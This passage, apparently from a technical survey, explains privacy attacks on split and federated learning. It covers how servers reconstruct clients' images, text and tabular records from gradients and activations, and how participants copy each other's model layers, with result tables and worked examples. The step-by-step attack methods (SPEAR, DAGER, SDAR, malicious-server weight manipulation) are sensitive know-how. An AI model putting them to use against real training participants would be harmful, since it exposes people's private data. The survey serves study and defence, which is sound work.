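Both steps use gradient descent to minimize the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the copy's output and the real activations. The first step also penalizes total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. This penalty favours smooth images, and the attack uses no other knowledge about the data. Erdoğan and colleagues often got poor results when they updated the input and the weights at the same time. Recovering one image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer.

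The attack was tested on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table shows how accurate the copy was on new images for each number of layers held by the client. The original models scored 98%, 88% and 71%.

| Client's layers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45% | 86.11% | 58.03% |
| 2 | 95.69% | 84.34% | 54.02% |
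| 3 | 93.75% | 81.24% | 55.15% |
| 4 | 76.27% | 66.17% | 43.69% |
| 5 | 65.27% | 11.54% | 46.75% |
| 6 | 63.30% | 16.12% | 18.54% |

With one to three client-side layers, the copies for the two simpler datasets classify new images nearly as well as the originals. To do this, a copy must process real images much as the client's layers do, which suggests that the architecture and the preference for smooth images removed most of the ambiguity. The copies for CIFAR-10 are clearly worse even with one client-side layer. With five layers, the accuracy of the Fashion-MNIST copy is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

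The attack recovers the inputs less precisely. Against trained clients, the mean squared error between the recovered and original images averaged 0.084 on MNIST, 0.149 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.083 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an all-black image would have an error of about 0.11 on MNIST, so 0.084 is not a close pixel-by-pixel match. However, a digit recovered with the wrong brightness or contrast has a large error but may still be easy to read. Errors were slightly higher against clients with random, untrained weights, at 0.097, 0.189 and 0.089, so an attacker can start before the network has learned anything.

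Erdoğan and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the client's layers to make their activations less statistically dependent on the inputs. With three client-side layers and the stronger setting, the client's accuracy on MNIST was 96.34%, and the server's copy scored 96.35%. The copy of an undefended client with three layers scored lower, at 93.75%, though the two clients trained for different lengths of time. The defence made the recovered images somewhat worse but did not stop the server from copying the model.

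The attack also works against many clients if they take turns updating one set of weights, because to the server they look like a single client with all the data. Giving the client more layers makes copying harder, but Erdoğan and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee security. It also reduces the computational savings that make split learning attractive to small hospitals.

### How clients copy the server's layers

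The server may also need to keep its layers secret from the clients. A company that trains a model with its customers may want to prevent them from getting a complete copy. Under split learning, each client already has the first part of the model, so it needs only the server's layers to complete it.

The gradients that the server returns contain information about those layers. In the small network, the client sends the activation 1 and the label 1, and the server returns 6. If the client knows that the loss is half the squared error, it can solve (w − 1) × w = 6 for the server's weight w and get 3 or −2. If it then sends the activation 2 and the label 1, the server will return 15 if w is 3 and 10 if w is −2, so two messages are enough to find w.

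In practice, the server changes its weights after each message. Here the weight would have moved to 2.98, and the second reply would be about 14.8. That is close enough to identify the weight, but in a large network with many clients, the weights can change so much that earlier replies no longer fit the current model.

Li, Rakin and colleagues designed five attacks of this kind on SplitFed. They assume that the malicious client knows the architecture of the server's layers and the loss function, and that the server returns gradients but not predictions. In each attack, the client trains its own version of the server's layers:

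- **Crafted inputs:** The client starts from random inputs and uses the server's gradients to change them until the server's loss for a chosen label is small. It then trains the copy on these inputs.
- **Generator:** The client trains a generator to produce such inputs.
- **Gradient matching:** The client trains the copy to return the same gradients as the server on images from a similar dataset.
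- **Direct training:** The client trains the copy on real training images that it holds, without using any of the server's gradients.
- **Soft labels:** The client does the same, but also asks for the gradient under every possible label to learn how the server's layers relate the classes to one another.

The attacks target VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier with 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the first setting, the server starts from a fully trained model and hardly changes it, and the client may hold 1,000 training images. In the second, the model trains from scratch with ten clients, each holding 5,000 images. The baseline is a client that trains a whole new network on its own images, without using the shared layers.

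| Attack | Trained model: 2 / 5 / 8 server layers | Training from scratch: 2 / 5 / 8 server layers |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | 91.64% / 83.46% / 35.48% | 85.99% / 35.58% / 15.34% |
| Generator | 91.86% / 84.93% / 18.82% | 85.99% / 40.03% / 17.49% |
| Gradient matching | 92.02% / 80.28% / 12.45% | 53.06% / 12.13% / 10.88% |
| Direct training | 92.05% / 90.82% / 70.28% | 90.58% / 89.86% / 78.64% |
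| Soft labels | 91.99% / 90.48% / 71.32% | 90.31% / 87.02% / 56.78% |
| Baseline | 49.64% | 72.63% |

Direct training is the hardest attack to prevent, because the client follows the protocol and sends nothing unusual. It keeps the client-side layers and trains its own replacements for the server's layers. With five server layers and training from scratch, its copy scores 89.86%, about 17 percentage points more than the client could achieve alone with the same images. The difference comes from the client-side layers, which it trained together with the other clients.

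Hiding the server's architecture would probably not help much. When Li, Rakin and colleagues gave the copy more, fewer, wider or narrower layers, most attacks worked about as well, and only gradient matching failed. Models for harder tasks were more difficult to copy. On CIFAR-100, direct training with 1,000 images and five server layers gave a copy more than 20 points less accurate than the original. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was about 10 points with only two server layers. Copying still worked well when the attacker had images from only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but much less well with two.

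The choice of cut therefore puts the two sides in conflict. A late cut leaves the server with few layers, which clients can easily copy, while an early cut makes attacks like *UnSplit* easier because the client has few layers. Li, Rakin and colleagues measured both effects on one network and found that adding server layers made copies of the model worse but reconstructions of the clients' images better. They concluded that the server's owner could not solve the problem simply by keeping more layers.

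A later attack sharpened this conflict. To protect the clients' data, Li, Chen and colleagues, in *EMGAN* (2024), chose the earliest cut at which the error of reconstructed images exceeded a set threshold. This gave the client six layers of VGG-11 and the server five. They then attacked the server's layers during training from scratch, where most earlier attacks had done badly.

Earlier attacks waited until the end of training, when the gradients are more stable. In *EMGAN*, the malicious client trains its copy from the first round and uses several generators in turn, so the copy learns from more varied artificial images. With no training images, the copy reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for the earlier generator attack. With 50 images, it reached 83.7%, compared with 71.7% for direct training. A client with almost no data can therefore obtain most of the model's accuracy, even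 when the cut was chosen to make the other clients' images hard to reconstruct.

Deng and colleagues try to make a stolen copy useless rather than impossible to obtain. The data owner replaces each true label with several invented ones and keeps the key secret, so only people with the key can interpret the model's answers. Outsiders who queried the finished model and trained a copy on its answers reached about 1% accuracy, no better than guessing. This result applies to outsiders who can only send inputs and read the answers, and it depends on the key staying secret. The participants who train the model have much more information, since each holds a segment of the network and sees the activations that the previous participant sends.

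## How much of the data can be recovered from a gradient or weight update, and does a large batch prevent it?

In federated learning and large-batch synchronous SGD, the server can sometimes reconstruct clients' training examples exactly from the gradients and weight updates they send. The 2018 table lists the same "Yes" for both methods under intermediate representations, but the risk varies a great deal with how many examples a message covers, how many training steps it combines, which kind of layer the data enter first, and whether the server follows the protocol.

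### How a layer's gradient reveals its input

A fully connected layer takes an input x and computes

z = Wx + b

Here W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases, adjustable constants that the layer adds to its sums. Each row of W, together with one bias, forms a unit, which produces one number in z. During backpropagation the client computes δ, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in z. The chain rule then gives two gradients, both of which the client sends:

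gradient for W = δxᵀ

gradient for b = δ

The first line means that the gradient for the weights of unit i is the input x multiplied by δᵢ. The gradient for that unit's bias is δᵢ. Unless δᵢ is zero, the server can recover x by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient.

Suppose the input is (2, −1, 3) and δ₁ is 0.5. The first unit's weight gradient is (1, −0.5, 1.5) and its bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, −1, 3), the client's exact input.

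Now the client adds a second example, x′ = (0, 4, 1), with δ′₁ = 0.1. This contributes (0, 0.4, 0.1) to the weight gradient and 0.1 to the bias gradient, so the sums are (1, −0.1, 1.6) and 0.6. The client sends averages, which are half these sums, but the factor of one half cancels when the weight gradient is divided by the bias gradient. The result is about (1.67, −0.17, 2.67), a mixture of five parts x and one part x′.

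ReLU can separate the two examples again. If z₁ is negative for x′, ReLU outputs zero and small changes in z₁ don't affect the loss, so δ′₁ is zero. Only x then contributes to the first unit's gradients, and the division returns exactly (2, −1, 3). *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with photographs. An image can be recovered from a unit that it alone activates, but if two images activate the unit, the result is a blend of both.

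If each example activates a random half of the units, a quarter of the units are active for exactly one example in a batch of four. In a batch of 20, only about one unit in 52,000 is. Simple division therefore works only for very small batches, and only if the data enter a fully connected layer first. From a deeper layer, the server recovers the activations of the previous layer instead of the data. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so its gradient mixes many patches of the image even when the batch contains a single image.

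### Gradient matching

Research on gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training examples from a gradient, grew rapidly after *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced a more general method. The server starts with a random input and label and computes the gradient they would produce. It then repeatedly adjusts both by gradient descent to reduce the difference between this gradient and the client's. The procedure resembles *UnSplit*, the attack on split learning, except that here the server already has the client's weights and needs to guess only the data.

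Zhu and colleagues reported reconstructions that matched images pixel by pixel and texts word by word. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* points out that their published code attacked a version of LeNet, a small early image classifier, that used smooth sigmoid activations instead of ReLU.

An attacker can match the gradient and still recover the wrong data. In the two-weight network used earlier, the input 2 with the label 1 and the input 4 with the label 5 both give the gradient (12, 2). If the server knows that the label is 1, only the input 2 fits. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the server can read the label from the gradient when the classifier uses the usual loss function, and many later attacks recover the labels before searching for the inputs. Attackers also narrow the search by favouring smooth images. A 2020 attack by Geiping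 and colleagues does this while comparing the gradients' directions, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

### Exact recovery of image batches

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) showed that an honest-but-curious server can exactly recover batches of more than one example if the network begins with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU. For several years, researchers had thought that such batches could only be recovered approximately.

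With B examples in a batch, the gradient for W is a sum of B terms of the form δxᵀ. Each row of the gradient is a mixture of the same B inputs, however many units the layer has. The server can therefore work out B if it is smaller than both the number of units and the number of values in each input, but it still doesn't know which inputs were mixed. Cut-layer activations leave the same kind of ambiguity.

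The zeros from ReLU resolve the ambiguity. The attack runs as follows:

1. The server splits the gradient into two smaller tables, one with mixtures of the inputs and one with mixtures of the examples' δ values.
2. It picks B − 1 units at random and finds the combination of the δ mixtures that is zero for all of them.
3. If those units were all silent for one example, the combination gives that example's own δ values, up to scale. About half of these are zero across the whole layer. A wrong combination mixes several examples and has far fewer zeros, so the server discards it.
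4. Once it has a good combination for every example, it uses the bias gradients to find the scale and solves for the inputs.

The server can check a recovered batch by running it through the network and comparing the resulting gradient with the one it received. The server needs no labels and no knowledge of what the data look like.

*SPEAR* used six-layer networks with 200 units per layer and batches of 20 images. It recovered 99% of batches on each of four image datasets, including photographs of 720 × 720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. On ImageNet photographs, its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was 124 decibels, which leaves only rounding errors. The baseline by Geiping and colleagues reached 19.6 decibels, even though it received the correct labels. At 20 decibels, the average squared error is 1% of the squared range of pixel values, and each further 10 decibels divides the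 error by ten.

The search takes roughly twice as much computation with each added example. At 24 images, the success rate in the network with 200 units fell to 63%, because more batches exceeded the limit of two billion random draws. The attack still recovered every batch from a network with 2,000 units. A rough reconstruction from gradient matching can also guide the choice of units. With this guidance and wider networks, the attack recovered all ten test batches of 50 images and six of ten batches of 100. The larger batches slowed the search but did not destroy the information.

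*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random draws with gradient descent, which searches directly for combinations with many zeros. The test networks had three hidden layers and classified CIFAR-10 images.

| Units per layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 25 | 77% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
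| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A different version of gradient descent raised the last figure to 77%. At every width, the attack fails above a certain batch size, which grows almost in proportion to the width. The attack therefore failed on a batch of 150 images in the network with 1,000 units but worked in the one with 4,000.

### Exact recovery of text

Text is easier to recover in one respect, because a language model builds it from a limited vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The server has the model, so it has the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

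*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses this to attack transformers, the standard architecture for language models. The gradients of a transformer's first attention layer contain mixtures of the embeddings in the batch, just as the gradients of a fully connected layer contain mixtures of its inputs. The server can test whether each token in the vocabulary has an embedding that fits these mixtures, without having to separate them.

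Suppose a batch contains two tokens, with embeddings (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1). Every mixture (p, q, r) of the two satisfies −13p − 2q + 8r = 0, and the server can work out this equation from two different mixtures. A token with the embedding (1, 1, 1) gives −7 instead of 0, so it was not in the batch. If the batch contained three tokens with unrelated embeddings, their mixtures would fill the three-dimensional space and every token would pass. The test therefore works only when the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers.

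A second step puts the tokens in order. In models such as GPT-2, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can rebuild each text from the beginning, one token at a time, checking each candidate against the gradient of the second attention layer. In BERT, each representation depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences, and the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable.

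The next table gives the share of words recovered from batches of film reviews. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 numbers and LLaMa-2 7B's have 4,096.

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 | LLaMa-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 98.0% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.8% | 97.9% |
| 128 | 0% | 99.7% |

With BERT, *DAGER* recovered 98.1% of the words from two reviews but only 37.1% from eight. With GPT-2, it recovered all the words from eight reviews, while an earlier gradient-matching attack recovered 6.8%.

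The limit applies to tokens, so the number of texts alone is a poor measure of the risk. The reviews were short, at most about 27 words each. Eight documents of 512 tokens would contain 4,096 tokens, which would reach the limit for LLaMa-2 7B. But the attack perfectly recovered a 512-token extract from a court case when GPT-2 trained on it alone. Larger models have longer embeddings, so they expose larger batches.

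### Batch size, local steps and training settings

The messages in large-batch synchronous SGD and federated learning differ in the number of examples and training steps they cover.

#### Which batch counts

In large-batch synchronous SGD, the large batch doesn't protect workers' data from the server. The server receives each worker's gradient separately, computed only on that worker's own batch, and the gradients are combined only when the server averages them. The large batch does make it harder for other clients to recover anything, because they see only the combined change in the weights.

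A FedSGD client's batch is its entire dataset. In the digit classifier described earlier, each client holds 600 images and the first layer has only 200 units, so the exact methods cannot separate the images. A worker that used the same network but sent the gradient for only 20 images would be close to the conditions in which *SPEAR* recovered 99% of batches.

Gradient matching also recovers images less accurately as batches grow, because the server has to guess more numbers. When Guo and colleagues tested the attack by Geiping and colleagues on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with batches of up to 64 images, reconstruction quality fell as the batch size or resolution increased. They prove that a bound on the error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values per image. The proof assumes that the mismatch between gradients has a single, bowl-shaped minimum,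 which is not generally true of neural networks, but their experiments show the same trend.

The quality of the reconstruction also depends on which images are in the batch. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the PSNR was 22.0 when all the labels differed and 14.0 when all were the same. Images of the same class produce similar gradients, so their contributions are harder to tell apart. A client with only one kind of example may therefore be harder to attack with this method than one with a varied dataset.

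In one comparison, the choice of network mattered more than the batch size. Reconstructions from ResNet-50 with a single image were worse than those from the smaller ResNet-18 with a batch of 64. Trained networks also leaked less than untrained ones, because their gradients differ less from image to image. The lower leakage from trained networks gives limited protection, since a server also receives updates from the early rounds of training.

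#### Several local steps

In FedAvg, the server sees only the total change in the client's weights. For the first layer and ordinary SGD with learning rate η, this is

change in W = −η · (δ⁽¹⁾x⁽¹⁾ᵀ + δ⁽²⁾x⁽²⁾ᵀ + ...)

change in b = −η · (δ⁽¹⁾ + δ⁽²⁾ + ...)

where the numbers in brackets count the steps, with one example per step for simplicity. The δ values change as the weights change, but the data do not. If a client has only the example (2, −1, 3) and takes two steps with δ₁ = 0.5 and then 0.4, the first unit's weights change by −η · (1.8, −0.9, 2.7) and its bias by −η · 0.9. Dividing the two again gives (2, −1, 3). The server doesn't even need to know the learning rate, because it cancels out.

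With several examples, the update still contains only mixtures of the client's own inputs, but local steps make the pattern of zeros less clear because a unit that is inactive for an example at one step may be active for it at another. This should make exact attacks less reliable without stopping them, and the experimental results are consistent with that.

*SPEAR++* attacked clients that made three passes over 20 images in batches of five, or 12 steps, and recovered 75% of the datasets. In the widest network, with 150 images and 75 steps, it recovered 92%. A reconstruction counted as successful at a PSNR of 25 decibels or more, far below the threshold of 90 for single gradients, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in the table above. Most images are still easy to recognize at 25 decibels.

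The attack in *DAGER* lost even less accuracy. When GPT-2 was trained on 16 film reviews in batches of four, the attack recovered 98.4% of the words after two passes over the reviews and 96.0% after twenty. The learning rate had more effect. With ten passes, raising it fivefold reduced recovery from 95.4% to 84.2%, because the weights moved further from the ones the server had.

#### Knowledge of the training settings

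Local steps hinder gradient matching more. To test a guess, the server has to simulate the client's whole local training and compare the resulting update with the real one. This requires the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, which a FedAvg server normally knows.

Guo and colleagues compared three servers on CIFAR-100. The first had the correct training settings, the second simulated training with the wrong settings, and the third treated the update as a single gradient. The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructed images.

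| Local passes | Batch size | Settings known | Wrong settings | No simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 11.0 |

Knowing the settings improves the reconstructions by up to about four decibels, but none of them is good. At 15 decibels, the average squared error is about 3% of the squared pixel range. Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg with several local steps resists this kind of attack on its own, and they advise clients to combine it with larger batches.

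Their figures don't support the second half of this advice for FedAvg. When the server knew the settings, reconstructions were better with batches of 16 than with single images. *DAGER* found the same for text, with the share of recovered words rising from 93.2% to 100% as the batch size went from two to 16. This is probably because larger batches mean fewer steps over the same data. A large dataset and many steps therefore help protect a client using FedAvg, while a large batch size can reduce that protection.

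### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can choose weights that make one example dominate the gradient. In the earlier calculation, the mixture contained five parts x to one part x′ because δ₁ was 0.5 and δ′₁ was 0.1. If the server reduces δ′₁ to 0.0001, the division gives about (1.9996, −0.9990, 2.9996), which is almost exactly x. This also works with hundreds of other examples in the batch, so a larger batch gives little protection.

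Guo and colleagues tested two attacks based on this principle. Robbing the Fed, a 2022 attack by Fowl and colleagues, inserts an extra fully connected layer at the start of the network. Its units respond to different levels of a simple property such as brightness, so many images are the only one in their batch to fall between two levels. With 1,000 units and batches of 64, the attack recovered 60 of 64 CIFAR-10 images and 61 of 64 ImageNet photographs exactly.

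The other attack, Fishing, changes only the weights. It makes the network less confident about a chosen class, which increases that class's share of the gradient. The server can then isolate the gradient of one image and apply gradient matching as if the batch contained nothing else. Batch size did not affect the results, but high resolution and complex architectures still did.

Tabular data, such as census or patient records, present a further difficulty for attackers because a mixture of two records may look like a plausible third. With a photograph, an attacker can usually see whether the reconstruction makes sense. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the server to distinguish real records from mixtures. Each unit in the first layer responds only to records above a certain threshold, so subtracting the gradients of units with neighbouring thresholds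 leaves the contribution of the records between them. The server then repeats the measurement with finer thresholds and tests algebraically whether it has isolated a single record.

In the main experiment, a client computed each gradient over 2,048 census records from California. The server recovered all of them within 11 rounds, with no false records, and could confirm this in the twelfth. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers recovered nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but it also produced about 430 mixtures of records, which the attacker could not distinguish from the correct ones.

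The attack on tabular data weakens when clients take several local steps. The next table shows the average number of records, out of 1,024, that the server recovered correctly after 30 rounds.

| Local passes | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 803 | 804 |
| 2 | 419 | 647 | 863 |
| 3 | 324 | 521 | 761 |
| 5 | 259 | 403 | 547 |

The number of steps again seems to matter more than the batch size. One pass in batches of 128, two in batches of 256 and five in batches of 512 all take eight to ten steps, and the server recovers between 547 and 647 records in each case. Even after 40 steps (the bottom left cell), it recovers a quarter of the records. It also produces false results, averaging 182 in the worst case.

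The danger of these attacks depends largely on whether clients inspect the model they receive. Guo and colleagues consider the attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes. Diana and colleagues assume that clients trust the server and use its weights without checking. Their attack leaves the architecture unchanged, and they describe ways to make the altered weights look more realistic. An inserted layer is easy to notice, but recognizing suspicious weights requires a test that ordinary training software does not run by default.

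### How often the conditions for success hold

Reports of successful attacks may exaggerate the danger if the experiments differ from real training. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, first posted in August 2025, examines this possibility for gradient matching by an honest-but-curious server. Its experiments favoured the attacker, with one image per batch, one local step and known labels.

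Of five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet at normal resolution, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognizable image. With a second image in the batch, Swin-T's reconstruction also became almost entirely noise. Its successor, SwinV2-T, revealed only faint traces of colour. The study also tested three object detectors, and none leaked a recognizable image in normal training.

A failed attack could mean only that the search was poor. To test this, the study moved step by step from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. If the gradient points towards the image, the step towards the image should reduce the mismatch most. For the three detectors, a random step reduced it more in 88% to 97% of cases. A search that starts from noise therefore gets almost no guidance towards the image, and more computing time would not help much.

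Small design choices had large effects on leakage. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations according to the average and spread in the current batch. When clients trained with fixed values instead, one of the detectors and one version of ResNet-18 began to leak. Another version of ResNet-18 leaked in normal training, even with batches of 16 small images, only because it applied normalization before each convolution instead of after it. Two of the five modern classifiers leaked clearly after the researchers adapted them to small CIFAR-10 images.

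Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. They found that gradient matching needs the fewest assumptions but performs poorly, and that its stronger variants need conditions that rarely hold. One works only with sigmoid activations, which few current networks use. Another needs a large set of images similar to the client's. A third uses a pretrained generator to produce convincing pictures, but it still produced them when the researchers replaced the real gradient with random noise and supplied the correct label. The pictures came from the generator and the label, so their realism did not show that the gradient had leaked anything.

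These results are strong evidence that an honest-but-curious server will seldom recover photographs from a large modern image classifier. Both evaluations associate exact recovery mainly with malicious servers, but neither tested *SPEAR* or *DAGER*, which work without altering the model. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks* also tested only one image per setting and gave the attacker no trained model of what the data look like. It warns that common medical imaging systems, which use small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the configurations that leaked.

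Researchers continue to develop defences on the assumption that the threat is real. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) presents a new defence and tests it on chest X-rays as well as ordinary photographs.

Real deployments meet only some of the conditions these attacks need. With FedAvg on phones, the server knows the weights and normally the training settings, but each update combines several local steps. Phones may hold very little data, which helps an attacker. A few hundred typed words would fall below GPT-2's limit of 768 tokens, so an attack like *DAGER* could recover them from the update of a transformer trained on them. A convolutional network trained on a phone's photographs would be much harder to attack.

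In large-batch synchronous SGD, each worker sends its own gradient after every step, with no local training to make the data harder to recover. If the workers held private data, their protection against the server would depend on the size of their own batches and on the architecture. For the same network and the same small amount of data per message, they would have less protection than FedAvg clients.

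Hospitals and banks often use fully connected networks for tabular records, the architecture that exact attacks require. However, an honest-but-curious server can use these attacks only when the batch has fewer records than each record has numbers. The house-sales dataset in *No More Guessing* has only 18 input features, so a batch of 18 or more would defeat them. This limit does not stop a malicious server.

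*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks* describes a Swedish case in which two health-care providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information and that gradient inversion could expose one participant's data to another. The providers did not extend the project. Their data were tabular, so the later experiments with photographs cannot show whether the authority was right. Judging that would require knowing the number of patients behind each update, the number of local steps and the design of the first layer.

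## How much of the data can be recovered from cut-layer activations?

In split learning, the client sends the server a separate list of activations for each example. A batch of 128 images produces 128 lists, whereas a worker in large-batch synchronous SGD would send one averaged gradient, and the server would have to separate the examples mixed in it. The main obstacle to recovering the images in split learning is that the server doesn't know the function that turned each image into its list.

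### One list per example, in every pass

The server also receives activations for each example again in every pass over the data. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) trained image classifiers for 20,000 steps with 128 images per step. A client with half of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would send activations for each image about 85 times, and they would differ each time because the client's weights change between passes.

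Secure aggregation can hide a federated client's update in a sum, but a split-learning server normally needs each example's activations separately to predict that example's label. Pasquini and colleagues note that the server therefore cannot aggregate activations from different clients. *Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) proposes a defence that does average activations over a group of clients, with each client predicting its own labels from the group's result.

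*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) points out that when split and federated learning are combined, clients send both activations and weight updates, and an attacker who uses both can reconstruct data more easily. This requires one party to see both, which the two separate servers in SplitFed are meant to prevent.

### When activations are hard to invert

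Vepakomma and colleagues rely on deep activations being compact and on ReLU discarding information. Both depend on the number of units in the client's layers.

A colour image from CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Zhu and colleagues attacked ResNet-20, a standard classifier for images of this size, which has nine blocks of two convolutional layers each. According to *LightSplit*, which repeated some of these attacks, the client sends 8,192 numbers per image if the cut comes after the fourth block and 4,096 if it comes after the seventh, both more than the image itself contains.

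Suppose the input is (2, −1) and the client's layer has two units that pass the numbers on unchanged. After ReLU, the output is (2, 0). A server that knows the weights can recover the 2, but it learns only that the other number is zero or less. If two more units compute the negatives of the inputs, the output is (2, 0, 0, 1), and the server can recover both numbers exactly. Each positive output gives the server an equation, while a zero shows only that a sum was not positive. A wide enough layer can therefore use ReLU without losing any information.

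If about half the activations after the seventh block of ResNet-20 are zero, some 2,000 positive numbers remain. That is too few to determine 3,072 arbitrary pixel values, but pixels in photographs follow patterns, and an attacker who has learned those patterns can fill in much of what the activations don't determine.

The client computes each layer from the one before it, so a later layer cannot contain more information about an image than an earlier one. Cutting the network at a later layer should therefore make reconstruction harder, as Vepakomma and colleagues expected. Their argument is strongest when the client has many narrow layers and the attacker knows little about the data.

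### What an attacker needs to know

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides reconstruction attacks into two groups. Optimization-based attacks search for an input that would produce the observed activations. Learning-based attacks train a model on auxiliary data to turn activations back into inputs. Zhu and colleagues compare five attacks by what the server must know or do:

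| Attack | Follows the protocol | Auxiliary data | Client's architecture | Client's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space hijacking | No | Needed, without labels | Helpful | Not needed |
| UnSplit | Yes | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| EXACT | Yes | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| PCAT | Yes | Needed, with labels | Helpful | Not needed |
| SDAR | Yes | Needed, with labels | Helpful | Not needed |

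Every attack in the table requires some knowledge of the client's model or data. Zhu and colleagues consider it an open question whether an attack could succeed without either, and suspect it would be very difficult.

An attacker may also obtain some inputs together with their activations and train a decoder directly on these pairs. *Computational Privacy with Split Learning* (Zhang, 2021) measured an attacker's strength partly by the number of leaked pairs. If all clients share the same client-side weights, a server operator could register its own client and produce as many pairs as it likes.

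Zhang studied split models after training, when the client still runs the first layers and the server runs the rest. Attacks are easier then because the client's weights no longer change. So a hospital that protects its data during training could still expose new patients' data when it uses the model.

### Building a substitute for the client's layers

PCAT and SDAR are attacks by an honest-but-curious server, so the client receives only correct gradients and has nothing to detect. Zhu and colleagues introduced SDAR (Simulator Decoding with Adversarial Regularization) and presented it at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025.

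Both attacks use a simulator, which is the server's substitute for the client's layers, and a decoder, which turns activations back into images. The basic version repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The server does its normal work. It uses the client's activations and labels to update its own layers, then returns the correct gradient.
2. It runs a batch of auxiliary images through the simulator and then through its own layers. It adjusts the simulator to improve the predicted labels but leaves its own layers unchanged.
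3. It trains the decoder to recover the auxiliary images from the simulator's outputs.
4. It applies the decoder to the activations the client sent.

The attack works because the server's layers have adapted to the client's. Suppose that in the two-weight network used earlier, the label is always 1.5 times the input, and training has ended with a client weight of 0.5 and a server weight of 3. The server knows its own weight and has an auxiliary example with input 4 and label 6. To predict this label, the simulator's weight w must satisfy 3 × w × 4 = 6, so w is 0.5, the same as the client's weight. The server can then divide each of the client's activations by 0.5 to recover the input.

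In a large network, many encodings can lead to the correct label, so the simulator may learn one that differs from the client's. When Zhu and colleagues tried the basic attack, the decoder recovered the server's own images well but failed on the client's.

PCAT improves on the basic attack in two ways. The server picks auxiliary images with the same labels as the client's batch, and it waits until the network has trained for a while before attacking. Neither change forces the simulator to use the client's encoding.

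#### The adversarial terms

SDAR adds this pressure with a discriminator, as in the generative adversarial networks described earlier. The discriminator receives activations and estimates the probability, d₁, that they came from the client and not from the simulator. The simulator's loss becomes

classification loss − λ₁ · log d₁

where λ₁ is 0.02. If the discriminator cannot tell the two sources apart, d₁ is 0.5 and the added term is about 0.014. If it is 99% sure that the activations came from the simulator, d₁ is 0.01 and the term rises to about 0.092. The simulator can lower its loss by producing activations that look more like the client's. The discriminator trains at the same time, so it becomes better at finding the remaining differences.

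The decoder has a similar term. A second discriminator compares the images decoded from the client's activations with real auxiliary images, which pushes the decoder to produce realistic ones. This term has a much smaller weight of 0.00001. In the standard protocol, the server also gives the labels to the decoder and both discriminators.

Most of the improvement comes from the simulator's adversarial term, which matches the activations. With the cut after the seventh block, the full attack's mean squared error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0212. The error rose to 0.0579 without that term, but only to 0.0234 without the decoder's adversarial term and to 0.0229 when the decoder and discriminators did not receive the labels.

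### How well SDAR reconstructs images

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, guessing the average colour of CIFAR-10 for every pixel gives a mean squared error of about 0.06. An attack has recovered something specific to the image only if its error is clearly lower. The next table shows the errors on ResNet-20, averaged over five runs. In the last two columns, the simulator had a different architecture from the client's layers.

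| Blocks held by the client | SDAR | PCAT | SDAR, different architecture | PCAT, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0103 | 0.0257 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0143 | 0.0289 |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0165 | 0.0433 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0258 | 0.0545 |

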